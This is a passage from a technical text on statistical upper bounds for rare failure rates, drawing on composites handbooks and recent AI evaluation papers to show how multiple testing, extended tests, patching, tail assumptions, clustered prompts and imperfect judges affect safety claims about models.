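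Overestimating a failure rate isn't always cautious. For a diagnostic test with no false positives in 13,000 results, *The First Positive* calculates the chance that a person who tests positive has the condition. The chance is 1.7% if the false-positive rate is at its upper bound and 100% if the rate is zero. A doctor who used the upper bound to be careful would tell nearly everyone with a positive result that they were probably healthy. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can make later predictions and decisions worse, and recommends using prior evidence instead.

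### Testing many behaviours at once

Suppose a developer tests a model for 20 harmful behaviours, with 299 independent trials for each, and the model does each of them slightly more than 1% of the time. Each test has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. If the developer publishes an upper limit of 1% for every behaviour with no failures, the report has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of containing at least one false claim.

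To make all 20 bounds hold with 95% confidence, the developer can divide the 5% by 20 and allow each bound a 0.25% chance of error. This works because the probability of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate error probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent. The condition for each behaviour becomes 0.99^n ≤ 0.0025. Since 0.0025 is 0.05 × 0.05, this takes about twice as many trials, 597 instead of 299.

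With m behaviours, the constant 2.996 becomes 2.996 + ln m, which grows so slowly that a thousand behaviours need only 3.3 times as many trials per behaviour as one. The total number of trials depends on whether the behaviours can share them. For 20 behaviours, 597 trials are enough if a judge can check every response for all 20, but the total is 11,940 if each behaviour needs its own prompts.

The developer doesn't need this correction if the rule is to certify the model only when all 20 tests are clean. A model that exceeds the limit for at least one behaviour can then be certified only if it passes the test for that behaviour, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But this rule makes it very hard for good models to pass. A model at a tenth of the limit for every behaviour would pass all 20 separate tests only 0.74^20 of the time, or about once in 400 attempts.

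A developer who tests 20 versions of a model and releases one that passes runs the same 64% risk if all 20 fail slightly more than 1% of the time.

### Stopping when the results look good

During an unbroken run of clean trials, a tester can look at the results before deciding when to stop, despite the common warning against doing so. Suppose the tester stops after n trials without a failure and reports an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the bound is false only if the clean run has lasted longer than 3/p trials. A run that long has a probability of about 5%, however the tester chose when to stop.

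Decision Science News, a blog, simulated testers who stop halfway to the first defect, and almost all of their upper bounds were above the true rate, p. We can check this by hand, because such a bound is too low only if the first defect comes after about 6/p trials, which has a probability of e^−6, or 0.25%.

Extending a test after a failure gives a bad system another chance to pass, even if each test is valid on its own. Suppose the plan was 299 clean trials for a limit of 1%, but one trial fails. The tester extends the test to 473 trials, which would be enough with one failure. After a second failure the tester extends it to 628, and after a third to 773, so a bad system has four chances to pass instead of one.

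| Tester is willing to go up to | Chance that a system with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|
| 299 trials | 5.0% |
| 473 trials | 7.6% |
| 628 trials | 9.3% |
| 773 trials | 10.7% |

A tester who reports "three failures in 773 trials" may have planned 773 trials from the start or reached that number by extending a shorter test. The chance of a false pass is about 5% if the number was planned and 11% if the test was extended, so readers need to know the plan as well as the result. With unlimited extensions, a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% would eventually pass.

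A tester who wants the option of extending the test can divide the 5% in advance among the planned stopping points. With four stopping points, each gets 1.25%, and the first requires 437 clean trials instead of 299.

### Patching a failure and keeping the earlier passes

Suppose trial 200 fails. The developer finds the cause, patches the system, confirms that it now handles the failed prompt, and runs another 100 trials without a failure. The developer adds these to the 199 earlier passes to get 299, and claims a failure rate below 1%.

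One objection is that the first 199 trials tested a different system. Retraining a language model to fix one response can change its responses to other prompts, so the earlier passes are evidence about the patched version only if the developer can show that the patch changed no other responses.

Even a perfect patch doesn't justify the claim of 299 passes. If a system has 1,000 separate faults, each of which causes a failure in one trial in 100,000, its overall failure rate is 1%. A patch that removes one fault and has no side effects lowers the rate only to 0.999%. The failure found in testing was also evidence that there were others like it, and a developer who claims 299 passes after the patch ignores that evidence.

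If a system's failure rate stays at about 1% after each patch, letting the developer patch one failure and keep counting until there are 299 passes raises the chance of a false certificate from 5% to 20%. The chance is 42% if two patches are allowed and 64% if three are. A developer who patches every failure will always reach 299 passes eventually.

After a patch, the count should therefore restart at zero, with new trials drawn from the population. Reusing the old prompts can only show that the patched system handles prompts that it has already seen or that the developer has already worked on.

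Restarting the count is not enough if the developer can restart any number of times. If the patches have no effect, a system that fails 1% of the time has about an even chance of passing at least one of its first 14 fresh tests. The developer can prevent this by making each new test stricter than the last. For example, the first test can have a 2.5% chance of passing a system at the limit, the second 1.25%, the third 0.625%, and so on, which keeps the total chance of passing such a system at or below 5%. For a limit of 1%, the first three tests need 368, 437 and 505 clean trials, and each later test needs about 69 more than the one before.

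## Bounds that assume a distribution, and what they risk in the tail

The weakest-specimen method needs 299 specimens for an A-basis value because it assumes nothing about how strengths vary. An engineer who assumes that strengths follow a normal distribution can calculate an A-basis value from 30. The engineer fits a normal curve to all the specimens, including the strong ones, and reads the 1st percentile off it. Bounds that assume a distribution can be badly wrong if the real distribution has a different shape in its lower tail.

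### The normal bound and its factor k

Two numbers fix a normal distribution: its mean μ and its standard deviation σ. The 10th percentile is 1.282 standard deviations below the mean and the 1st percentile is 2.326 below it. The engineer doesn't know μ or σ, only the sample mean x̄ and the sample standard deviation s. Both may be off, so the bound has to sit further down:

bound = x̄ − k × s.

The factor k must be large enough that the bound is no higher than the true percentile in 95% of samples. Writing z for 1.282 or 2.326, the bound is correct when x̄ − ks ≤ μ − zσ. Rearranging this and multiplying by √n/σ gives

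[√n(x̄ − μ)/σ + z√n] / (s/σ) ≤ k√n.

The first term in the square brackets is a standard normal variable and the second is a constant. The denominator is independent of both, and its distribution depends only on n. The ratio therefore has a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality z√n. The factor k is the 95th percentile of that distribution divided by √n. Since μ and σ have dropped out, the same k works for every normal population.

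The factors below come from MIL-HDBK-17-1F's *Statistical Methods*, the old composites handbook.

| Specimens | k for B-basis | k for A-basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.58 | 37.09 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 5.74 |
| 10 | 2.36 | 3.98 |
| 30 | 1.78 | 3.06 |
| 100 | 1.53 | 2.68 |
| 1,000 | 1.35 | 2.43 |
| No limit | 1.28 | 2.33 |

With unlimited data, k equals z and the bound is the true percentile. In small samples, k is larger than z, mostly because the spread is uncertain. For an A-basis value, a typical error in the sample standard deviation s moves the bound about 1.6 times as far as a typical error in the sample mean.

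The formula gives a valid bound from very few specimens, but the bound can vary widely from sample to sample. In one of the handbook's examples, five specimens broke at 226, 227, 226, 232 and 252 ksi. Their mean is 232.6 and their standard deviation is 11.13, so the B-basis value is 232.6 − 3.407 × 11.13, or about 195 ksi. By the handbook's calculation, if the material really has a mean of 230 and a standard deviation of 10, the next five specimens could easily give a B-basis value as low as 180 or as high as 220. The true 10th percentile would be 217.

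### Thirty strengths and four methods

Another of the handbook's examples has 30 compressive strengths, three from each of ten batches. The batches do not differ significantly, so the handbook pools them. The mean is 124.50, the standard deviation is 8.37 and the weakest specimen broke at 107.79.

The normal B-basis value is 124.50 − 1.778 × 8.37 = 109.6. The distribution-free value is the lowest strength, 107.8. For an A-basis value, the normal formula gives 98.8. The distribution-free method gives no usable A-basis value, because the lowest of 30 strengths is a lower bound on the 1st percentile with only 26% confidence.

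The normal method is also more sensitive to data errors. One of the 30 strengths was first recorded as 1444.5 instead of 144.45. Uncorrected, this error would make the normal B-basis value −261, an impossible strength, because it raises s far more than it raises the mean. The distribution-free value would still be 107.8. The handbook's outlier screen catches the error.

Strength data can also follow other families of distributions. A lognormal distribution is one whose logarithm is normal, so the engineer takes the logarithm of each strength, applies the normal formula and converts the result back. A Weibull distribution has a scale α and a shape β, and the share of the population weaker than x is

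F(x) = 1 − exp(−(x/α)^β).

Engineers use the Weibull distribution for brittle materials, in which a specimen breaks at its weakest flaw. Following the handbook, they choose the α and β that make the observed strengths most probable, here 128.39 and 15.35. The estimated 10th percentile is α × 0.10536^(1/β) = 110.9, where 0.10536 is −ln 0.9. To turn this estimate into a bound, they multiply it by exp(−V/(β√n)), where V plays the same role as k and is 5.057 for a B-basis value from 30 specimens. The result is 104.4.

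| Method | B-basis value | A-basis value |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 110.2 | 101.1 |
| Normal | 109.6 | 98.8 |
| Weakest specimen | 107.8 | needs 299 specimens |
| Weibull | 104.4 | 85.3 |

Assuming a distribution doesn't always raise the bound. The Weibull B-basis value, for example, is below the weakest specimen. The choice of distribution family also matters more further into the lower tail. The three distribution-based values differ by about 6 for the B-basis and about 16 for the A-basis.

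### How the handbook chooses a family

Under MIL-HDBK-17-1F, the engineer tries the Weibull, normal and lognormal distribution families, in that order. For each one, the engineer calculates an Anderson-Darling statistic, which measures the gap between the fitted curve and the data, with extra weight on the tails. A formula converts this into an observed significance level, the probability that a sample drawn from that family would fit at least as badly. The engineer uses the first family whose level is above 0.05. If all three fail, the engineer uses methods that assume no family, such as reporting the lowest measured strength.

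For the 30 compressive strengths, the Weibull level is 0.058, so the Weibull distribution just passes and the handbook's B-basis value is 104.4. The normal distribution fits much better, with a level of about 0.4 on the same kind of test. The handbook recommends Weibull even when another family fits better, because theories of how fibres and fibre composites break predict a Weibull distribution, though it mentions using the best-fitting family as an alternative. If almost the same data had given a Weibull level of 0.049, the B-basis value would have been 109.6. The 95% confidence doesn't account for this, because the formulas treat the family as known before the test.

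Edser calculated B-basis values from 18 specimens for seven properties of a composite, and assuming a Weibull distribution gave a lower value than assuming a normal one for all seven. For the ultimate strength of specimens with a hole, the Weibull value was 362.6 MPa and the normal value 380.9 MPa. Edser judged from histograms that the Weibull distribution was the most appropriate, but 18 specimens are too few for a histogram to show much about the shape of a tail.

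One example that needed the fallback has 97 measurements of the strain at which specimens broke. One specimen broke at 1,300, and the next lowest value was 5,500. Nobody could find a reason for the low value, so it stayed in the data under the handbook's rules. All three families failed the test, so the fallback was used, and it gave the fifth-lowest measurement, 5,900, as the B-basis value.

That is a correct use of a B-basis value, which allows a tenth of the population to be weaker than that value. But an evaluator looking for rare failures would care most about the specimen at 1,300. In a test of an AI system, a genuine rare failure can look just like an outlier, so an evaluator who discards outliers without finding a cause may discard the only failure in the sample.

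### Hanson-Koopmans bounds

With fewer than 29 specimens, the weakest one is not a valid B-basis value, and the data may not fit any of the three families. The Hanson-Koopmans method is for such cases. It doesn't assume a family, but it does require the logarithm of F(x), the share of the population weaker than x, to be a concave function of x.

When log F(x) is concave, its slope never increases as the strength x increases. Towards lower strengths, log F(x) therefore keeps falling at least as steeply, so the share of weaker specimens shrinks at least exponentially. Normal, Weibull and lognormal distributions all meet this condition. A population with a small, separate group of flawed specimens doesn't meet it, because F(x) hardly changes between the flawed group and the rest and then rises again, which makes log F(x) steeper.

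If x₁ is the weakest specimen and x_r is the rth weakest, the B-basis value is

B = x_r × (x₁/x_r)^k.

On a logarithmic scale, the bound is k times as far below x_r as the weakest specimen is. MIL-HDBK-17-1F lists r and a new set of k values for each sample size. In its example, 15 compressive strengths narrowly fail the tests for all three families, with significance levels of 0.047, 0.039 and 0.035. For 15 specimens, r is 8 and k is 1.540. The weakest strength is 114.56 and the eighth-weakest is 133.44, which gives a B-basis value of 105.5. The handbook prints 104.4, which doesn't match its formula. The normal formula would have given 112.5, so the weaker assumption lowers the design strength by about 6%.

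As the sample grows, the method becomes the distribution-free one. At 28 specimens, k is 1.010, so the bound is almost exactly the weakest strength, and from 29 specimens the engineer can use the weakest strength as the bound. An A-basis version uses the weakest and strongest specimens, and its k falls to 1 at 299 specimens. For the 30 strengths in the table above, the A-basis version gives a bound of 81.1, compared with 85.3 assuming a Weibull distribution and 98.8 assuming a normal one.

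The handbook reports substantial evidence that composite strengths meet the concavity condition, and it usually recommends the method for small samples. An engineer can't confirm either the concavity condition or normality from 15 specimens, but the concavity condition rules out fewer populations.

### Why handbooks ask for more specimens than the formula

The normal formula gives an A-basis value from two specimens, with a k of 37, but the minimum is 55 specimens in CMH-17, even under its reduced scheme, and 100 in MMPDS. CMH-17 also sets a minimum number of batches, which according to Edser is ten for both A-basis and B-basis values under the full scheme, and five for A-basis and three for B-basis under the reduced scheme. The full-scheme B-basis figure needs checking against the handbook, because it is twice the reduced scheme's figure for the stricter A-basis value.

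The minimums exist partly because designers treat a basis value as a property of the material, so they want a second test programme to give roughly the same number. The example with five specimens shows how far apart two properly obtained results can be. MIL-HDBK-17-1F suggests that an A-basis value needs about three times as many specimens as a B-basis value to be equally repeatable, if the coefficient of variation is below 15%.

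Choosing a distribution family from a small sample also involves "considerable uncertainty", according to the handbook, and k doesn't allow for it. A k of 3.41 for five specimens covers the risk of misestimating μ and σ in a normal population, but not the risk that the population isn't normal.

The minimum number of batches guards against a different error. The formula treats specimens as independent draws, but specimens from one batch may all be strong together. For the 60 Toray specimens, the normal formula gives an A-basis value of 547.7 − 2.807 × 21.63 = 487.0 ksi. The method that allowed for differences between the five batches gave 452.5 ksi, and it could not have estimated those differences if all 60 specimens had come from one batch.

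### Choosing a sample size from the margin

A handbook's minimum sample size is the same for a material that barely meets its requirement and for one that exceeds it easily. *A Margin Based Approach to Determining Sample Sizes via Tolerance Bounds* (Newcomer and Freeland, 2013) proposed choosing the sample size from the expected margin instead. Newcomer and Freeland worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which tests components of US nuclear weapons and often has few units available to test.

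Suppose a component must keep some measurement below a limit. The margin is the distance between the true 99th percentile and the limit. A good component can still fail certification because the upper tolerance bound is higher than the true percentile and may exceed the limit. The method finds the smallest sample size for which good components fail at most 20% of the time. For each combination of margin and sample size, a computer draws many random samples from the assumed distribution, calculates the bound for each, and counts how many bounds are within the limit.

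| Margin, in standard deviations | Units for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 |
| 1 | 34 |
| 1.5 | 19 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 |

These numbers are for normal data and a bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. In one example, engineers had measured all 150 units of a component at production. The standard deviation was 0.73 and the 99th percentile was about 5.6, against a limit of 7.1. The margin of 1.5 is about two standard deviations, so 13 units would be enough to test later whether the component still met the requirement.

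A pass/fail test would need 299 units without a failure to support the same 1% limit. At a margin of one standard deviation, the true failure rate of a normal population is about 0.044%. A component with that margin has an 80% chance of passing with 34 measured units and an 88% chance of passing the 299-unit test. Measuring how close each unit came to failing therefore needs almost nine-tenths fewer units, if the normal assumption is right.

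Newcomer and Freeland also calculate that a good component with a margin of 1.5 standard deviations has only about a 33% chance of passing when the sample is seven units instead of 19.

Misjudging the margin is less dangerous than assuming the wrong distribution. If the true margin is smaller than expected, the component will probably fail the test, but the bound still holds with 95% confidence. The wrong distribution can make the bound too optimistic, so that a bad component passes more often than it should. Thirteen units are too few to show that the distribution is wrong. Newcomer and Freeland recommend starting with at least 30 when engineers don't know the distribution, and they warn that a normal distribution often describes the tails of real components poorly. The smallest samples in the table are for cases where engineers already know a good deal.

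### Two tails that agree at 2% and differ at one in a million

Assuming the wrong distribution usually causes limited error at the 1st percentile. A normal distribution and a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom can illustrate what happens further into the tail. Both are bell-shaped, but the t distribution has heavier tails. It is scaled here so that both have the same mean and standard deviation.

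| Standard deviations below the mean | Share further below, normal | Share further below, Student t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 13% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.59% |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.18% |
| 5 | 0.000029% | 0.067% |

The normal and t distributions give almost the same probability of a value beyond two standard deviations. Beyond five, the probability is about 3 in 10 million under the normal distribution and about 7 in 10,000 under the t distribution, which is 2,300 times as high.

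Suppose the population follows the t distribution, but an engineer uses the normal formula with so much data that k has fallen to its limit. The A-basis value is then 2.326 standard deviations below the mean, and 1.5% of the population is weaker than that instead of 1%. The B-basis value is slightly lower than necessary, with 7.9% of the population below it instead of 10%. For a limit of one in a million, the same method puts the bound 4.753 standard deviations below the mean, but about 830 in a million fall below it. More data wouldn't correct these errors, because they come from assuming a normal distribution.

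In this example, the error is a factor of 1.5 at the 1st percentile, the lowest percentile aircraft engineers use, and a factor of over 800 at one in a million.

The handbook's 30 compressive strengths show the same problem with real data. The Weibull, normal and lognormal distributions all pass the goodness-of-fit test. Suppose a part fails if its strength is below 85, well below the weakest specimen. The fitted Weibull puts the failure rate at about one in 560, the normal at one in 830,000 and the lognormal at one in 120 million. Calculating bounds instead of estimates wouldn't settle which family is right. The normal formula gives a 95% lower bound of about 73 on the strength that all but one in a million specimens exceed, but the Weibull estimate of that strength is 52, even before allowing for uncertainty.

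A goodness-of-fit test can't show which of them is right in the far tail, because it compares a curve with the sample, and the sample has almost no specimens there. Even if the population follows the t distribution, 30 specimens have a 98% chance of including none that is five or more standard deviations below the mean. For 300 specimens the chance is still 82%. With 300, the test may well show that the population isn't normal, since a t distribution also differs in the middle. The engineer would then look for another family that fits the middle better, but a better fit there wouldn't show which family was right at one in a million.

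A population can also be normal everywhere except the far tail, like the aircraft parts described earlier, one in a thousand of which had a hidden flaw. If one specimen in 10,000 is flawed, a sample of 300 includes none of them 97% of the time. The data are then just what a normal population would produce, so no test on them could reveal the flaw.

The engineer needs about three million specimens to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the weakest millionth of a population. Certifying that limit without assuming a distribution takes the same number, so testing the assumption in the tail, where it matters, requires as many specimens as measuring the failure rate directly.

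The assumption can still be reasonable if evidence from outside the sample supports it. The handbook prefers the Weibull distribution because of theories about how fibres break, not because of how well the curve fits 30 points. But such a theory describes one way of failing, and doesn't cover others, such as a part made from the wrong material.

### When an AI evaluation has a score to fit

These methods need a smoothly varying measurement from every trial, including those that pass, and failure has to mean crossing a fixed threshold. The smallest distance between a robot and a person during a task would qualify, because 40 cm is safer than 4 cm and contact is a distance of zero. The scores that Liu and colleagues' learned evaluator gives to a language model's responses might also qualify, if a higher score means a response is closer to harm.

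Many AI tests give only pass or fail. The parser in Reichherzer and colleagues' experiment checks only whether the code contains an unsafe comparison, so a pass doesn't show how close the model came to writing one. Angell and colleagues' judge gives one of five scores, which is slightly more informative but still too coarse for fitting the tail of a smooth curve. With results like these, the evaluator has to count failures.

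A finely graded score, such as a classifier's probability that a response is harmful, isn't always suitable either. If the model either refuses or complies in full, few scores fall in the middle, and the variation among the refusals may have nothing to do with how likely the model is to comply. A curve fitted to the refusals would then predict almost no failures, for the same reason that a curve fitted to sound specimens doesn't describe flawed ones. This kind of population violates the Hanson-Koopmans condition too.

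Evaluators often convert probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and can look more like a normal distribution. In an invented example, the log-odds of 300 responses have a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 1, and a response counts as harmful above 0, six standard deviations from the mean. If the mean and standard deviation are exact, a normal distribution predicts about one harmful response in a billion, or two or three a day for a service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day. The t distribution from the earlier example predicts about one in 3,500, or 700,000 a day. In either case, the 300 responses would probably include no harmful ones. Some methods for language models fit an assumed distribution to the model's internal scores (logits) or a Gumbel tail to the upper tail of measured failure probabilities, and extrapolating from these fits carries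 the same risk.

An evaluator can use scores without extrapolating. The highest of 299 independent scores is an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution. If two versions of a model each complete 299 trials without exceeding a failure threshold of 0.75, the pass/fail bound is 1% for both. But if their highest scores are 0.20 and 0.70, the evaluator has a reason to look more closely at the second version, although neither result shows how often scores will exceed the threshold.

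## Dependent samples, imperfect judges and shifted conditions

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, that the judge recognises every failure, and that the test conditions match those in which the system will be used. When an assumption fails, the formula still gives a bound, but that bound may no longer hold with 95% confidence. A tester can often correct the bound, which usually makes it looser.

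### Do the batches differ?

An engineer who ignores differences between batches can set the design strength too high, as the Toray composite showed. *A User's Guide to RECIPE* (Vangel, 1994), a manual for software that calculates basis values, lists the tensile strengths of 31 carbon-fibre specimens from six batches. The batch averages range from 298 to 339.

*MIL-HDBK-17-1F Volume 1, Chapter 8 Statistical Methods* uses the k-sample Anderson-Darling test to check whether k batches could have come from one population. The engineer sorts all n strengths and, at each one, compares the share of each batch that is weaker with the share of the whole sample that is weaker. If no two strengths are equal, the test statistic is

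ADK = (n − 1)/(n²(k − 1)) × Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ (nFᵢⱼ − nᵢHⱼ)² / (Hⱼ(n − Hⱼ) − n/4).

Here nᵢ is the size of batch i, Hⱼ is the number of specimens in the whole sample weaker than the jth weakest, and Fᵢⱼ is how many of those are in batch i. The jth specimen counts as half. The denominator is smallest at the two ends of the range, so differences in the tails get extra weight.

ADK averages about 1 when the batches come from one population. For Vangel's data it is about 2.4, which is above the critical value of about 1.6 given by the handbook's formula, so the engineer concludes that the batches differ. The test has a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there. It can also miss a real difference, especially with only five specimens per batch, so a pass doesn't prove that pooling is safe.

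### A basis value that allows for batches

When the batches differ, the handbook uses analysis of variance (ANOVA). This method treats each strength as the sum of an overall mean, a normally distributed shift shared by the whole batch and a normally distributed deviation for the specimen. The population is now specimens from random future batches, so its variance is the between-batch variance plus the within-batch variance. In Vangel's data these are about 164 and 135, so the standard deviation S is √299, or about 17.3.

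The basis value is x̄ − T × S. Chavez-Salas and Castillo give the formula for T:

T = [k₀ − k₁/√m + (k₁ − k₀) × √(u/(u + m − 1))] / (1 − 1/√m).

The number of specimens per batch is m, with a small adjustment when batches are unequal in size. The ratio u compares the variation between batches with the variation within them and is close to 1 when the batches don't differ. The factors k₀ and k₁ are the normal factors from the previous section for sample sizes equal to the total number of specimens and the number of batches, respectively.

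If u is 1, T equals k₀, and the specimens count as independent. If u is very large, the specimens in a batch are nearly copies of one another and T approaches k₁. In Vangel's data, u is 7.3, and the factors for a B-basis value are k₀ = 1.77 and k₁ = 3.01. T is therefore 2.56, and the B-basis value is 316.0 − 2.56 × 17.3 = 271.7. Pooling the specimens as one sample would have given about 287.

With very few batches, the method can give values too low to use. In another of Vangel's examples, a manufacturer had two batches of three specimens. The mean strength was 88.6 and the weakest specimen broke at 81.3, but the B-basis value was only 34.6 because two batches give little information about how much batches vary. Assuming that a second manufacturer's three batches varied as much as the first's raised the B-basis value to 71.9. Chavez-Salas and Castillo label ANOVA results from fewer than five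 batches "estimates" instead of basis values.

The 95% confidence is also approximate. Vangel simulated the two-manufacturer example and found that the true confidence was between 93% and 97%, depending on how strongly specimens in a batch resembled each other.

### How many independent trials is a sample worth?

The within-cluster correlation r measures that resemblance. It is the between-batch variance divided by the total variance, or 164/299 = 0.55 in Vangel's data. When n observations come in clusters of m, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent observations. Statisticians call this multiplier the design effect. Dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

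n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With r = 0.5, thirty coupons in three batches of ten are equivalent to 30/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 5.5, independent coupons. Thirty coupons in ten batches of three are equivalent to 15. The handbook suggests using r = 0.5 for planning when the true value is unknown. It also suggests spreading specimens over as many batches as possible, although testing a new batch costs much more than breaking a few extra specimens from an old one.

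In a language-model test, a prompt is like a batch and the responses sampled from it are like specimens. If an evaluator samples 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and r is 0.1, the 100,000 responses are equivalent to 100,000/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 9,200, independent trials.

Sampling the same prompts more often would add very little. As m grows, each prompt's value approaches 1/r independent trials, which is ten here, so the 1,000 prompts can never be worth more than 10,000 independent trials. Using 10,000 prompts once each would reach that figure with a tenth of the responses. More responses to one prompt show more precisely how the model handles that prompt, but give no information about prompts missing from the test. If the model fails only when asked about one obscure drug that no prompt mentions, a million responses will not reveal the failure. Rewording a prompt may change its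 failure rate, but the reworded versions still share a topic.

### Correlations in recent evaluations

Recent papers report very different amounts of clustering. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studied which individuals language models name in their answers, with 20 responses per prompt. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.258, so 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

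*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation between results on questions from the same rule averaged 0.896, so the whole benchmark gave only as much information as about 130 independent questions. When the paper treated each rule as one observation, it found no statistically significant difference within any of the four closest pairs of top models.

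*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each. At temperature 0 the repeated answers were nearly identical, so treating all 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to them in one cluster. For one of its measurements, counting responses separately would inflate the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

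Clustering sometimes has little effect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Arena, where people compare models' answers. Prompts repeated so rarely that allowing for clusters left the standard errors essentially unchanged.

### Clusters in a test with no failures

The bootstrap, a common way to allow for clusters, draws many new samples from the data and measures how much the result varies. The software library *evalci* (2026) draws whole clusters instead of single responses. This is sensible when some trials fail, but when none do, every new sample also contains no failures, and the method returns an interval from zero to zero.

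Small samples can make intervals unreliable even when some failures are observed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated clustered questions and compared several ways of calculating intervals. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size tested.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against using the effective sample size in an exact bound such as Clopper-Pearson, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Using it in the rule of three is also unreliable, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, and the chance of seeing no failures depends on more than the variance. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own failure rate and those rates follow a beta distribution.

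The size of the difference is easy to calculate for 1,000 prompts with 100 failure-free responses each.

| Assumption about responses to the same prompt | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Independent | 3 in 100,000 |
| r = 0.1, beta-binomial | 13 in 100,000 |
| r = 0.1, a few prompts fail 10% of the time and the rest never | 30 in 100,000 |
| r = 0.1, effective sample size in the rule of three | 33 in 100,000 |
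| No assumption | 300 in 100,000 |

The effective sample size is slightly conservative here, and two models with the same r give bounds that differ by more than a factor of two. All three middle rows require a value for r, which cannot be estimated from a test with no failures. The evaluator could borrow r from a more common failure, but would not know whether the rare failure clusters in the same way.

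The last row avoids the problem by counting prompts instead of responses. The chance of seeing no failures in 100 responses to a prompt is never higher than the chance of seeing none in a single response, so 1,000 independent prompts provide at least as much evidence as 1,000 independent trials, however correlated the responses to each prompt are. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, instead build doubts about independence into a conservative Bayesian bound.

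Developers therefore need to publish the counts for both prompts and responses. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. It reports harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt, but not how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can bound the share of prompts that lead to harmful behaviour but cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

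### When the judge misses failures

Suppose a judge flags a share s of real failures and never raises a false alarm. If the failure rate is p, the flagged rate is sp. After n independent trials without a flag, sp is at most about 3/n, so the bound on the failure rate is

p ≤ 3/(ns).

*Catching One in Five* (2026) measured an s of about 0.2 for a language model that judged AI agents handling transactions. With that judge, 299 trials without a flag support a failure-rate limit of 5% instead of 1%. Supporting a limit of 1% would take about 1,500 trials without a flag.

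The paper goes further and calls a near-zero flag rate uninformative about the true failure rate. That is too strong if the judge catches a fifth of the failures the system produces, because enough trials without a flag would then give a useful bound. But the paper's 0.2 refers to patterns of failure, not individual failures. A judge could always catch one pattern and always miss four others. If all the system's failures followed those four patterns, s would be zero and no number of trials without a flag would bound the failure rate.

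The evaluator can estimate s by planting known failures among the responses. Suppose the judge flags all 50 of them. To keep 95% confidence overall, the evaluator can split the 5% risk of error equally between the bounds on s and the flagged rate. The lower bound on s is then 93%, and the upper bound on the failure rate becomes about 4/n. This works only if the planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones, because obvious examples would make the judge look better than it is.

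Asking the same judge several times doesn't help much, because a judge that misreads a response will usually misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

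A judge that also flags a share f of harmless responses has a flagged rate of sp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (flagged rate − f)/(s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with s and f estimated from responses with known true labels. The correction can work well when failures are common. If a judge flags 12% of responses, catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, the corrected failure rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 8%.

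Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000. Among 10 million responses, even a judge that catches every failure will flag about ten real failures and 1,000 harmless responses. The number of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 32, which is enough to hide the ten failures. If the evaluator knew the false-alarm rate f exactly, they would still need about 400 million responses for the failures to stand out by two standard errors. In practice, the evaluator also has to measure f. Measuring it to within 1% of its value, an error as large as the true failure rate, would take about 100 million correctly labeled harmless responses.

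The corrected rate can be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier had wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so f was about 3.2%. Whenever the flagged rate was below f, the paper's method set the corrected rate to zero, which is an estimate of the true rate and not a bound on it.

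*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when s and f are close together. It also notes that reusing s and f for a different model assumes the judge makes the same errors on both models. A developer who calibrates a judge on an old model and applies it to a new one relies on that assumption.

For rare failures, having people review every flagged response is better. In the example, they would read about 1,010 responses instead of 10 million. If they confirm ten failures and the judge missed none, the 95% upper bound is about 1.7 in a million. Reviewing flags removes false alarms but not misses, so the evaluator should set the judge to flag more responses, even though this means more reading.

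### When use differs from the test

Software engineers call the mix of demands on a system its operational profile. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) study what a tester can claim when the test profile differs from the real one.

A simple correction is possible if no prompt is more than M times as likely in use as in the test. Let Q(x) be the probability of prompt x in the test, P(x) its probability in use, and h(x) the chance that the system fails on it. Then

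failure rate in use = Σ P(x)h(x) ≤ M × Σ Q(x)h(x).

The last sum is the failure rate in the test. After n clean trials, it is at most about 3/n, so the failure rate in use is at most about 3M/n. This assumes that the system treats the same prompt the same way in both settings.

In the invented example below, the test and real traffic contain the same prompts within each type of message, but in different proportions.

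| Type of message | Share of test | Share in use | Ratio |
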